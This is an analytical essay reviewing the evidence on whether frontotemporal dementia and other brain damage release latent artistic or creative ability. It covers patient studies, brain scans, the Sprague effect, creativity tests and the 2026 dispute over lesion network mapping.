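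Two years later, Miller, Cummings and colleagues published *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), based on interviews with 69 patients about their visual abilities. Five (7%) had become visual artists early in the disease. Four of them had the temporal variant, an older label that largely corresponds to the semantic variant. In *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000), Miller's group compared 12 patients who had gained or kept a musical or artistic ability with 46 who had not. The 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones. Because the comparison was between patients, the 12 may simply have kept visual abilities that the others had lost.

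### Anne Adams

Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist, has the best claim to originality among these patients. Seeley, Matthews and colleagues report in *Unravelling Boléro* (2008) that she developed an intense drive to make visual art in the decade before her language began to fail. In her best-known work, she translated the musical elements of Maurice Ravel's *Boléro* into a painting. Adams eventually developed non-fluent progressive aphasia. Ravel also had a progressive aphasia.

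Brain scans showed severe degeneration in the left frontal and temporal areas. They also showed more grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells) and more blood flow than normal at the back of the right hemisphere, in areas that combine information from several senses. Seeley and his colleagues suggest that these areas can give rise to visual creativity, and that damage to the left frontal lobe can release it. Miller similarly said in Blakeslee's *A Disease That Allowed Torrents of Creativity* that the frontal cortex usually inhibits these areas, and that creativity emerges when this inhibition is lifted.

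The order of events makes this hard to confirm. According to NEJM Clinician, Adams took up painting about ten years before her diagnosis and reached her creative peak six years before it. The scans taken at her diagnosis therefore followed many years of intensive painting, which could itself have enlarged the brain areas she used, or she may always have had more tissue there. As the disease advanced and she became nearly mute, her paintings moved towards photographic realism. If damage releases originality, it is odd that her most original work came so early, though mild damage might be enough to release it, and later damage might destroy other abilities a painter needs.

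Her life also changed in ways that had nothing to do with dementia. At 46 she left her research to nurse a son who had been in a car accident, as Potter (2008) recounts in *Much Madness is Divinest Sense*. He recovered much faster than anyone expected, and she decided to pursue other interests instead of returning to science. She had always loved music and the arts and had dabbled in them before. Many people with free time and an old interest take up painting in middle age, although few paint a piece of music, as she did with *Boléro*.

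### Seventeen patients out of 689

Friedberg and colleagues carried out the largest count of patients with new artistic activity. They started with 734 people with FTD or a related disorder whom the University of California, San Francisco had seen between 2002 and 2019, and excluded 45 without available clinical records. One neurologist read the records of the other 689, looking for new visual artistic skills, a substantial increase in the amount of art, or a change in style that a loss of knowledge about objects could not explain. Two other people read 68 of the records without knowing her conclusions, and the three agreed closely.

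The 17 patients who met at least one criterion made up 2.5% of the total, and the eight who were new to art made up 1.2%. The much higher figure from 1998 may be partly due to the method, since Miller's group asked patients directly about visual abilities, while Friedberg's relied on clinicians' notes.

None of the three criteria requires the art to be good. The researchers collected work from 11 of the 17 patients, including paintings, quilts, jewellery and pottery, but report no ratings of its quality. Bright colours were common and human faces were rare. Two patients with the semantic variant made animal sculptures that lacked the features of any particular species. This distinctive style probably reflects lost knowledge of what animals look like. Many of the patients worked very hard on their art, typically for many hours a day (UCSF, 2023).

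*The Dementia Spurring People to Paint* (Keppler, 2024) profiles two men whose artistic activity changed in very different ways. Victor Wightman, a struggling lawyer, painted fish and whales all over the walls of his house, and later stick figures and bright patterns on furniture. When he could no longer lift his arms, he stood over the canvas, and in his last days he held the brush in his teeth. David Wetzl was already an established artist who had made whole paintings in metallic greys, and he switched to bright colours after his diagnosis. Wightman painted far more and Wetzl changed his style, but neither change is a gain in skill.

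Wightman is almost certainly also the patient in a 2009 case report about an "emerging visual artist" with FTD and motor neurone disease, since he had both diseases and his mother co-wrote the report. A later review of published cases lists that patient as having had no previous interest in art, but according to Keppler, he had dabbled in sketching. This small error exaggerates the transformation, as the retellings of Tony Cicoria's story do.

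### Would they have taken up art anyway?

The patients were about 65 on average when Friedberg's group scanned them, an age at which many healthy people have time for a new hobby. The researchers did not count how many people of that age without dementia had taken up art. The study included 51 healthy people, but only as a comparison for the brain scans. If one in 500 people in this age group took up art seriously each year, about seven out of 689 would do so over five years, close to the eight newcomers the researchers found. The true rate could be several times higher or lower.

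A comparison between types of FTD is more informative, because the background rate should be about the same in all of them. Eight of the 120 patients with the semantic variant qualified (6.7%), against nine of the other 569 (1.6%). If the type of disease made no difference, at least eight of the 17 would have the semantic variant only about once in 200 times. So something about this variant probably makes new artistic activity more likely. It could be the release of a visual ability, but people who are losing their words also have a reason to prefer pastimes that don't depend on language.

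The study's setting could also have inflated the overall rate. Miller directs the clinic and had been publishing on artists with dementia since 1996, so families of patients who painted had a reason to go there, and staff had a reason to ask about art. This would explain the excess in the semantic variant only if families or staff were especially alert to art in those patients, which is possible because most of Miller's early cases had that form of the disease.

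Most of the 17 began their new activity when the first symptoms of FTD appeared or shortly afterwards, and four began before any symptoms. Early damage could explain this timing. A simpler explanation may be that only people in the early stages are well enough to take up a demanding hobby. Friedberg told Keppler that patients usually still function well at that point.

The test results suggest something similar. For each of the 17 artists, the researchers chose three patients with the same diagnosis and a similar age, education and stage of disease, whose artistic behaviour had not changed.

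| Measure | 17 artists | 51 other patients | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General mental function (out of 30) | 27.1 | 22.7 | Yes |
| Copying a complex figure (out of 17) | 15.3 | 14.6 | No |
| Drawing the figure from memory after ten minutes (out of 17) | 9.9 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Correct new designs in one minute | 8.2 | 6.5 | No |
| Share with disinhibited behaviour | 53% | 75% | No |

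The artists had better memories and better general mental function than the other patients, but they were not clearly better at copying. The copying test was the study's closest measure of drawing skill, but both groups scored near the maximum, so it could not have identified exceptional ability. The artists' behaviour was also no more disinhibited, which is a problem for the idea that patients with the disease paint because they have lost their social inhibitions.

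### What the scans show

Friedberg and her colleagues then looked for what was different about the artists' brains. They first mapped each patient's atrophy, or loss of brain tissue, by comparing the amount of grey matter at each point in the brain with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex, education, handedness and head size. The expected amounts came from a model based on 397 healthy people. The artists' atrophy maps did not differ significantly from those of the other patients.

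Fifty-one patients had much the same damage as the 17 artists but produced no new art. This weakens the defence that new abilities are rare because the damage has to be in the right place. Both groups were matched to have the same mix of diagnoses, which made large differences in damage unlikely, and a study with only 17 artists could have missed a small difference. Still, the location of the damage, at least as MRI measures it, did not distinguish the artists from other patients with the same type of FTD.

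Second, the researchers looked at what the damaged areas normally do. They took the 1% of points with the most atrophy in each patient and used brain scans of 175 healthy people lying at rest to calculate how activity at those points correlated with activity everywhere else. A positive correlation means that two areas tend to become more active together, and a negative one means that one tends to become less active as the other becomes more active.

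In healthy people, activity in the areas damaged in each of the 17 artists correlated negatively with activity in the dorsomedial occipital cortex, a region near the midline, towards the top of the occipital lobes. This region helps people reach for objects and picture things in their minds. Friedberg and her colleagues infer that damage to the front of the brain disinhibits it, which may predispose some patients to make art. Alzforum's *In FTD, Brain Atrophy Lifts Lid on Creative Circuits* likewise says that the damaged areas appeared to suppress activity in this region. But a negative correlation doesn't establish that one area suppresses the other, and these scans could not show whether the region was more active in the patients.

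A similar but smaller cluster appeared for 45 of the 51 patients who had not taken up art. All six patients without it were in the non-artistic group, which would happen by chance about one time in six. A direct statistical comparison of the two groups' maps found no difference, either among all patients or among only those with the semantic variant. The result may therefore reveal something about FTD in general, but it doesn't explain why these 17 people made art.

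Since only a minority of patients take up art, Friedberg and her colleagues suggest that disinhibition leads to art only under certain conditions, such as a latent artistic talent or an encouraging environment. Some popular accounts are less careful. Scientific American's *A Rare Form of Dementia Can Unleash Creativity* says that the disease "can release the creative potential of the brain's visual areas". The explanation based on latent talent is a version of the latent-capacity hypothesis, but it counts against premise 5, that what holds for these people holds for everyone. If a latent talent explains why only these few patients paint, then most people presumably lack it.

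The groups did differ in a third analysis, which examined structural covariance, the tendency of two brain regions to be large or small together across a group of people. Among the artists, those with more tissue in the dorsomedial occipital region also had more in the left motor cortex, near the part that controls the right hand. The other patients showed no such relationship, even in a smaller comparison group that also matched the artists on general mental function.

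A link between vision and the drawing hand is plausible, but a correlation among 17 people can easily be a fluke, especially when researchers search the whole brain without correcting for the number of places they looked. If the correlation is real, many hours of making art may have changed both regions, or the patients may have had this trait all their lives and been predisposed to art by it, as Friedberg and her colleagues point out. The researchers compared different people and did not measure growth in anyone, although Keppler describes the finding as an increase in the volume of the motor cortex.

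The most suggestive result comes from a woman with the semantic variant who had two PET scans of her brain's glucose use, 14 months apart. She started making pictures between the scans, after she had begun to have trouble finding words. Glucose use fell in her frontal and anterior temporal lobes, as it normally does in this disease, but rose in ten other regions, most of them in the occipital lobes. In the dorsomedial occipital region, it rose from exactly the healthy average to 0.83 standard deviations above it, a level that about one in five healthy people would match or exceed.

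The disinhibition hypothesis predicts this result, which is the study's only comparison of the same person before and after taking up art. But she was already drawing with coloured pencils by the second scan, and looking closely at pictures could have increased activity in her visual areas. The study also had no repeated scans of similar patients who did not take up art. If those patients show the same increase, it cannot explain why she began.

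### Creativity tests

Patients with FTD do badly on standard tests of creativity. In *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment that some of them published in 2010. They gave the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking to 17 patients with the behavioural variant of FTD, 17 healthy people and 12 people with Parkinson's disease without dementia. The test asks for as many ideas as possible, in words and in drawings. Scorers count the ideas (fluency), the different categories they fall into (flexibility) and how many of them are statistically rare (originality).

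The patients with FTD scored worse than both other groups on all three measures. Some of their answers looked original, but these often came from repeating themselves or from sexual disinhibition, which the researchers did not see in the other groups. They called such responses "pseudo-creative" and argued that apparent artistic talent in these patients comes from the release of involuntary behaviour. *Employing Verbal Divergent Thinking to Mitigate Cognitive Decline*, a review of the field, describes a later study by another group in which patients with FTD also did worse than healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease on both verbal and visual tests.

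A more recent study suggests why. The neurologist Victor Altmayer and his colleagues examined 27 patients with the behavioural variant and 29 controls (Paris Brain Institute, *How the architecture of the prefrontal cortex shapes our creativity*, 2026). They looked at the front of the prefrontal cortex, where a network involved in free association meets one involved in deliberate control. The more distinct the two networks' connections were, the better people were at deliberately producing creative ideas. In the patients, the networks had become less distinct.

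These results do not directly contradict Miller's, because the two groups of researchers studied different people. De Souza and colleagues tested ordinary patients with the behavioural variant, while new artists are most common in the semantic variant. Even at the overall rate of 2.5%, a sample of 17 patients would most likely include no new artists. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, as far as they know, nobody has given such tests to one of the exceptional patients. Their results show that FTD does not generally make people more original, but do not rule out that it did so for Anne Adams.

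In *Creativity, brain, and art*, Zaidel (2014) reviewed professional artists with damage on one side of the brain, usually from a stroke or a tumour. Most kept making art, sometimes prolifically, but they did not become more creative. She concludes that creativity is more sensitive to brain damage than productivity, talent or skill. A patient with FTD could therefore paint constantly, and fairly well, while having fewer new ideas than before.

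### Having artists judge the work

Unlike Friedberg's group, de Souza and colleagues asked artists to judge a patient's work. The patient, an 83-year-old retired dental secretary in Brazil, had never had much interest in art. She began to draw compulsively every day while also bingeing on cookies, repeatedly checking her handbag and eating a banana at exactly ten o'clock each morning. Twelve professional artists who knew nothing about her illness or training scored 20 drawings she had made over about three years.

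The average score for overall creativity was 6.6 out of 10, but the artists disagreed widely. Their individual averages for her technique ranged from 0 to 10. Many found the drawings beautiful and original, while one compared them to the work of his or her six-year-old daughter. Two of the artists have identical averages on all nine measures, which suggests that they worked together or that someone copied a row of the table by mistake. The scores have no reference point because the artists did not also judge drawings by healthy beginners.

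The change over time is more useful, since each artist judged both early and late drawings. Scores for novelty, abstraction and repetition rose significantly from the first half of the period to the second. Scores for technique and overall creativity also rose, but not significantly. So her drawings became more unusual and more repetitive, but there is only weak evidence that they became more skilful. The rise in novelty is hard to reconcile with the view that such art is merely repetitive behaviour, but a judge cannot tell whether she intended a strange composition or had trouble planning the page.

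In 2007, Katherine Rankin and colleagues compared art by patients with FTD with art by patients with Alzheimer's disease and by healthy older people. De Souza and colleagues report that the patients with the behavioural variant had trouble producing new ideas and that their pictures had simplified figures and disordered compositions. Rankin's group thought the pictures might still have artistic value because they were less bound by convention. De Souza and colleagues doubt that the patients broke with convention on purpose, and note that Rankin's judges were scientists interested in art, not professional artists.

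Skill in copying is easier to judge because there is a model to compare with. In *Performance of patients with frontotemporal lobar degeneration on artistic tasks*, Anauate, Bahia and colleagues (2014) asked four patients and a group of healthy people to make a coloured-pencil copy of a landscape by Alfred Sisley and then reproduce it as a collage. The patients scored 17.5 out of 24 for the copy, against 22.7 for the healthy group, and also did worse on the collage. But there were only four patients, their dementia was moderate to severe, and they had not been chosen for their artistic activity. The study shows that FTD usually harms the skills that art requires, at least by that stage, so a patient who improves for ten years is all the more unusual.

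### Patrick's hats

Didic, De Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, respond to the claim that this art is only pseudo-creative. Their patient, Patrick, was a French physiotherapist who became restless and began making sexual jokes at 53. Doctors diagnosed the behavioural variant two years later, although his scan showed severe atrophy in both anterior temporal lobes, slightly worse on the left. He collected shells, scraps of metal and other discarded objects, some from around dustbins, and stitched or glued them onto hats, shoes and clothes. His wife, Ana, a doctor, found the results "strangely beautiful" and encouraged him. A relative of hers co-directed a documentary about him.

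Didic and colleagues argue that there is no sharp line between normal and pathological behaviour, and therefore no sharp line between creative and pseudo-creative work. They note that van Gogh and Ravel might not have produced their work if they had had typical brains. They accept the usual definition of creativity, that the work must be original and valuable, and say that Patrick's work qualifies because it was new and making it did him good.

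The first part of this reply is reasonable. A compulsion can produce good art, and nobody dismisses a healthy artist's work because the artist was obsessive. The argument about value is weaker, because it counts the benefit to Patrick instead of the benefit to other people. Gardening or long walks might have done him just as much good, but that would not have made him creative. The only evidence on whether other people would value the hats is the opinion of his family and the filmmakers. There is also no measure of his skill from before or after he became ill.

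Didic's co-author Altmayer had found reduced creativity in patients with the same diagnosis. The two findings are compatible if the disease makes it harder to come up with ideas on request but gives a few patients a strong urge to make things. Didic and colleagues propose roughly this. They think that Patrick's illness weakened a brain system that adapts behaviour to social cues and disinhibited another that drives self-initiated action, which let his own desires take over. They call the result a "craving". They did not test this in Patrick, but they cite his restlessness and lack of apathy as support. If they are right, the disease released his wish to make things, and he could have decorated the hats with abilities he had always used.

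## When damage to one brain region improves another's work

Premise 4 of the latency argument is that the healthy brain was suppressing the new ability. Seeley and Miller relied on it when they suggested that damage to the frontal lobe had released Anne Adams's visual creativity. In a few experiments, damage to one part of the brain has improved another part's work, and suppression is the best explanation. But these experiments concern simple abilities, such as noticing something off to one side. The evidence about creativity is much weaker, and part of it depends on a brain-mapping method that researchers have debated since January 2026.

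### How losing one region can help another

Before disinhibition, one brain region, A, sends signals that reduce the activity of another region, B. In the cortex, A usually does this indirectly, by exciting small inhibitory neurons inside B. When injury or disease destroys A or cuts the fibres that carry its signals, the undamaged B becomes more active or gains more influence over behaviour because A no longer competes with it. B already had the machinery for anything it can do straight after the damage.

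In a 1996 review in the journal *Brain*, the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur used the term "paradoxical functional facilitation" for better performance on some task after damage to the nervous system, whatever the cause of the improvement. Kapur later sorted such paradoxes into five forms in *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions* (2011). In one form, "lesion facilitation", patients do better than healthy people. In another, "double-hit recovery", a second injury repairs a problem caused by an earlier one. Acquired savants would be cases of lesion facilitation, but the best evidence for disinhibition comes from double-hit recovery, in which patients only regain what they had lost.

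Some writers use Kapur's term very loosely, even for changes that are not really improvements. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* applies it to savant syndrome and new artistic ability, but also to delusions about other people's identity and the loss of visual imagery in dreams.

Several processes other than disinhibition can make someone better at a task after brain damage:

| Process | What happens | When performance improves | Did the ability already exist? |
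| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinhibition | An intact region loses a signal that held it back | At once, without practice | Yes |
| Compensation | Intact regions take over a task, or the person finds a way around the loss | Gradually, with use | Partly |
| New growth | Neurons form new connections | Over weeks or months | Not in its final form |
| Loss of a misleading habit | The person stops making an assumption that leads to wrong answers | At once, but only where the assumption misleads | Yes |

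The timing of an improvement is the best clue to its cause, but a single injury can set off more than one of these processes. *Functional Consequences of the Disturbances in the GABA-Mediated Inhibition* describes how inhibition drops around an injury to the cortex and connections that were present but silent begin to work. Experience then stabilises a lasting rewiring of the circuits. The early change is release and the later one is new growth, so a doctor who first sees a patient after six months cannot easily separate them. Researchers learned of most of the savants in the case reports later than that.

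### Cats that began to see again

The classic demonstration of disinhibition is the Sprague effect, which James Sprague reported in 1966. A cat that loses a large part of its right visual cortex stops responding to anything on its left. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019) describes this loss as severe and permanent. Sprague found that further damage could reverse it. He removed the left superior colliculus, a small midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, or cut the fibres connecting the left and right colliculi. The cat then began to notice things on its left again, although *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes the recovery as only partial.

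The usual explanation is that the two sides of the midbrain compete. The right visual cortex normally supports the right colliculus, and without that support, inhibition from the left side suppresses the right colliculus. The second operation removes the inhibition. The right colliculus was intact throughout, and the cat had used it all its life, so the operation freed an existing function. The cat gained no new skill and did not see better than a healthy cat.

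The effect therefore supports premise 4 less than it first appears to. The premise says that a healthy brain suppresses a working function, but Sprague showed only that a damaged brain can do so. The left side suppressed the right colliculus only because the first operation had upset the balance between them. In an animal with no other damage, losing a colliculus does harm. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* cites work on primates in which such an injury made the animals neglect the opposite side.

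The source of the inhibition also proved difficult to identify. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, it is the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, whose fibres run through one colliculus on their way to the other. Sprague cut these fibres when he removed the colliculus. Ibotenic acid, which disables neurons but spares the fibres passing between them, does not produce the effect when injected there. Treffert infers from the location of savants' injuries that the damaged regions had been inhibiting the visual system. In Sprague's cats, the same inference would have wrongly identified the colliculus as the source, even though a surgeon had placed the damage exactly. The inference is much less reliable after a head injury or in dementia, where the damage is widespread and affects many fibres.

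Relearning is another possible explanation for double-hit recovery. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, simulated a brain that hears a word and has to repeat it. The intact model got 95% of words right after 100 trials. Damage to the connections between its regions reduced this to 62%. Adding mild damage to the connections within a region at the twentieth trial raised the final score to 84.5%, because the model relearned faster. More severe damage of the same kind reduced the final score to 34%.

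Relearning isn't necessary, though. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports a Sprague-like effect in a network of 19 artificial neurons whose connections could not change, so inhibition between competing units is enough. Simulated evolution had added the inhibition to cancel a disruptive input, even though removing the input would have been simpler. The inhibition did not hide a useful ability, and suppression in a real brain could have a similar origin.

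It is unclear how far the Sprague effect extends to primates. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) recorded from the colliculus of two monkeys while temporarily silencing the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. The average response of 115 neurons to images fell by 98%. Silencing the opposite colliculus did not restore the responses, which suggests that the monkeys' midbrain had little vision left to release. However, drugs that silence neurons often spare passing fibres, as ibotenic acid does. If Katz and colleagues used such a drug, the inhibitory fibres from the substantia nigra would have kept working, and the test could have missed the effect.

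Double-hit recovery occurs in people, though rarely. Sajid and colleagues cite a patient who ignored things on the left after damage to the right parietal lobe and recovered after a second injury, to a left frontal area that controls eye movements. Kapur cites a patient whose speech sounded foreign after brain damage, a condition called foreign accent syndrome. The accent went away after a stroke in the cerebellum. These patients also regained abilities they had had all their lives.

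### Attention in healthy people

To test premise 4 properly, researchers need to switch off part of a healthy brain and see whether anything improves. In 2001, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues did this by disrupting the parietal lobe on one side with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), which uses magnetic pulses to briefly change the activity of a patch of cortex. Each parietal lobe directs attention mainly to the opposite side of space. After the pulses, people became better at detecting targets on the same side as the stimulation, the side the undisturbed lobe handles.

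Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret (2006) attribute such results to reduced competition between the hemispheres in *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans*. Each parietal lobe inhibits the other, so a temporary "virtual lesion" in one makes the other more responsive.

This result supports premise 4 better than anything in the savant literature. The people were healthy, so no earlier injury had upset the balance, and they had no time to grow new connections or practise a new skill. The stimulation freed some existing capacity that the brain suppresses to keep attention evenly divided. But this capacity was ordinary attention, which these people used every day, not a hidden talent, and they became only somewhat better at it. If the two hemispheres compete for attention, a gain on one side may also mean a loss on the other.

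### A puzzle that is easier with frontal damage

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues reported in 2005 that some patients with brain damage were better than healthy people at a type of matchstick puzzle. The matchsticks form a false equation in Roman numerals, and the solver has to make it true by moving one stick. A difficult example is III = III + III. The answer is to turn the plus sign into another equals sign, which gives III = III = III. According to *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, 82% of patients with damage to the lateral (outer) part of the frontal lobes solved difficult problems like this one, compared with 43% of healthy people.

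This is lesion facilitation in Kapur's sense, and the gap is large. The likely reason is that most people assume only the numbers can change and an equation has a single equals sign. These assumptions save time in ordinary arithmetic, and the lateral frontal cortex probably helps to impose them. Patients who have lost part of it consider a wider range of moves. They could already read Roman numerals and move matchsticks, so the damage gave them no new skill but let them use an ordinary ability without an assumption that is wrong for this puzzle.

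A healthy person who fails to solve the matchstick puzzle will usually understand the answer on seeing it, because they were missing only one idea. Playing the piano, however, requires movements that a person doesn't gain by giving up a false assumption. The matchstick result is more relevant to copying a picture, where knowing what the object is may interfere, as with Snyder's upside-down face.

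### Original ideas after brain damage

Controlled lesion studies have come closest to testing artistic creativity by asking patients for original ideas. In *Creative cognition and the brain*, Abraham, Beudt and colleagues (2012) gave several creativity tests to patients with damage to different brain regions and to matched healthy people, and accounted for differences in IQ. Two patient groups did better than the healthy people in one respect. They were less constrained by a prominent example when coming up with their own ideas. One group had damage to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the frontal lobes, and the other to the basal ganglia, deep structures involved in movement and habit.

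As with the matchsticks, these patients seem to have avoided a misleading influence, and nothing suggests that they acquired a skill. The advantage was also narrow. Most of the patient groups were worse than healthy people at giving relevant responses, and patients with basal ganglia damage produced less practical inventions. Abraham and colleagues call the study exploratory and accepted results that showed only a strong trend if the effect was at least medium-sized. With several tests and groups, one or two such advantages could be due to chance.

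Patients with lateral frontal damage produced fewer original ideas than healthy people, although damage to roughly the same region had helped Reverberi's patients. Both results make sense if this region narrows and organises a search, which helps people keep producing new ideas but hinders them when the answer is somewhere unexpected. If so, it is misleading to say that lateral frontal damage "releases creativity", because whether it helps depends on the task.

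The frontal pole results conflict more directly. De Souza and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Simone Shamay-Tsoory's group gave the Torrance test to patients with damage to the frontal pole, to areas further back in the prefrontal cortex, or elsewhere. Those with frontal pole damage did worst, especially on originality. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, so both may be right. A patient could be good at ignoring examples and still have few ideas that nobody else has. Even so, the study that found a benefit showed only that frontal pole damage made people less distractible in one respect.

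An experiment with electrodes also suggests that creativity depends on working brain tissue. University of Utah Health (2024) describes how researchers temporarily dampened parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when the mind wanders, while participants thought of uses for objects. The participants' ideas became less creative, although their minds wandered as usual. This means that damage to some regions will reduce creativity, but it doesn't rule out that another region suppresses it.

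### A brain circuit for creativity

*Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to identify a region that suppresses creativity. The team began with 36 imaging studies in which a total of 857 people, mostly healthy young adults, did something creative in a scanner, such as improvising music, drawing, writing or thinking of unusual uses for objects. The studies reported 415 points of increased activity, scattered across the brain. For each study, Kutsche and colleagues used resting scans of 1,000 other healthy people to calculate how activity at those points correlated with activity elsewhere, much as Friedberg's group had done for damaged areas.

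Activity at the points from 86% of the studies, or about 31 of the 36, correlated negatively with activity in the right frontal pole. Random points and points from studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, did not show this to the same extent. Points from 30 further imaging studies of creativity also fell within the circuit more often than expected by chance.

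Kutsche and colleagues suggest that the right frontal pole actively suppresses creativity and that damage to it causes paradoxical functional facilitation, though they say this is speculative. Isaiah Kletenik, a neurologist and one of these colleagues, says in Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Identify a Brain Circuit for Creativity* that to be creative "you may have to turn off your inner critic".

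The imaging data do not establish this. As with Friedberg's scans, a negative correlation does not prove suppression, and researchers commonly subtract the brain's average signal from such scans, which by itself makes some correlations negative. Kutsche and colleagues also did not show that the right frontal pole becomes less active when people are creative, because most imaging studies report only increases in activity. De Souza and colleagues describe an earlier pooled analysis of imaging studies in which parts of the frontal pole became more active during creative tasks. A person without an inner critic would presumably have more bad ideas as well as more good ones. The dementia patients whose answers de Souza and colleagues called "pseudo-creative" may be an example.

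Because imaging cannot establish causation, Kutsche and colleagues compared their circuit with data on brain damage from 56 of co-author Abraham's patients. The frontal pole group had damage in areas that correlate positively with the right frontal pole, while the lateral frontal group had damage in areas that correlate negatively with it. This matches the groups' test results, in which the frontal pole group was the least impaired and the lateral frontal group the most. The difference between the two groups' positions in the circuit was highly significant.

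Kutsche and colleagues had only one combined damage map for each of five patient groups, not the location of each patient's damage. They measured how strongly each map was connected to each of the 36 imaging studies, which gave 180 values, and ran the statistics on those. The significant result therefore shows that the five damaged areas differ in their connections, not how reliably patients with the same damage perform. Only one of the five groups provides evidence on whether frontal pole damage makes people creative, and its higher overall creativity was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include Shamay-Tsoory's patients, whose results point the other way.

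The dementia data came from 189 studies of seven diseases. In the semantic variant of FTD, 75% of the points where tissue had shrunk lay in areas whose activity correlates positively with that of the right frontal pole. In the non-fluent variant, 68% lay in areas where the correlation is negative. Kutsche and colleagues think this fits reports of increased creativity in the semantic variant and decreased creativity in the non-fluent variant. But the evidence for a decrease is one case report, and Anne Adams, the most original artist in the dementia literature, had the non-fluent variant. The behavioural variant also fits the circuit for increased creativity, yet patients with it do badly on creativity tests.

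Kutsche and colleagues also examined the patients with FTD whom Friedberg and colleagues had studied. The areas that had shrunk in the new artists correlated negatively with the creativity points (p = 0.04), while the areas that had shrunk in the other patients showed no correlation (p = 0.86). These results don't establish a difference between the groups, because one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. They report no direct comparison, and when Friedberg's group compared the artists' connectivity maps with the other patients', they found no difference.

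### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Kutsche and colleagues used a version of lesion network mapping, which Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others developed in 2015 to explain why injuries in quite different places can cause the same symptom. Fox is also a senior author of the creativity study. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers mark the location of each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
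2. Using resting scans of about 1,000 healthy people, they calculate how activity at that location correlates with activity everywhere else. This gives one map for each patient.
3. They keep only the strong correlations in each map.
4. They lay the maps on top of each other and look for regions that appear in most of them.

The regions researchers find form the network that supposedly underlies the symptom. To study creativity, they use the points of activity from each imaging study in place of a patient's lesion. More than 200 published studies have used the method, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

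In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the method produces almost the same network whatever the condition. Van den Heuvel had noticed that the published maps for addiction, psychosis, migraine, insomnia and vertigo looked alike. When the researchers used randomly placed lesions instead, they got essentially the same map. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), this happens because the method repeatedly samples the same standard table of connections.

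A simplified calculation, which leaves out the thresholds in step 3, shows why this matters. Let *C* be the table of correlations between every pair of locations in the healthy brain. Let *x* stand for one patient's lesion, with a 1 for each damaged location and a 0 for every other. The patient's map is then *Cx*, and the average map for *n* patients is

(*Cx*₁ + *Cx*₂ + … + *Cx*ₙ) / *n* = *C* × (the average lesion)

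If the lesions are scattered widely enough, their average is spread almost evenly over the brain. The map then just shows each location's average correlation with the rest of the brain, which is highest in well-connected hubs and doesn't depend on the patients' symptoms. The map does contain information about the condition if the lesions cluster, because their average is then uneven. It is still unclear how much of a published map comes from the hubs and how much from the condition.

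Defenders of the method reply that they already correct for this by comparing the map for one symptom with maps for others and looking for what differs, a step called specificity testing. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist at Harvard, and Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that their findings were specific to each condition. They complain that van den Heuvel's team left out specificity testing. Van den Heuvel doesn't think extra tests can fix a method that draws every network from a single table, and his co-author Luca Cocchi told The Transmitter that the method is "probably not salvageable". Both sides have a stake in the outcome, and Fox holds intellectual property in the use of connectivity maps to guide brain stimulation. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method,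 thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions. He also points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

The most useful reply is a stricter test by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They move each lesion to a random place in the brain, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlap, then make a new map, and repeat this 10,000 times. A region counts as part of the network only if it appears in the real map more often than expected from the random maps, so the threshold is higher for a hub than for a poorly connected region.

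The visual cortex passed the test for lesions that impair vision, and the hippocampus and other memory areas passed for lesions that cause memory loss. No region passed for migraine, random lesions, or a mixture of lesions from ten conditions. The migraine data consisted of only 11 brain regions, so the test may have been too weak to find a real network. Still, van den Heuvel seems to be right that an impressive map can be meaningless, though some maps do seem to be meaningful, as his critics argue.

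### What is left of the creativity circuit

Like Kutsche and colleagues, Cui and colleagues applied their method to imaging studies of healthy people. They recovered the expected networks for language, movement and thinking about other people, so the general approach can work with this kind of data. They did not test creativity.

Kutsche and colleagues compared their results with random points, which makes it unlikely that the link to the right frontal pole is purely a product of hubs. But they used only one set of random points, whereas Cui and colleagues used 10,000 rearrangements, and random points don't cluster as real brain activity does. The comparison with working memory partly addresses that problem. The map of connections also needs a closer comparison, with tasks that resemble the creative ones but require no originality, such as playing a memorised tune or copying a drawing. Many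 of the original studies included such controls in their own experiments.

The claim that damage to this circuit makes people more creative is weaker. The semantic variant destroys the anterior temporal lobes, so the damage will match any network closely connected to them, whatever that network does. The same doubt applies to Friedberg's occipital finding, which also relied on brain connections in healthy people. This could explain why most patients who had not taken up art showed a similar result.

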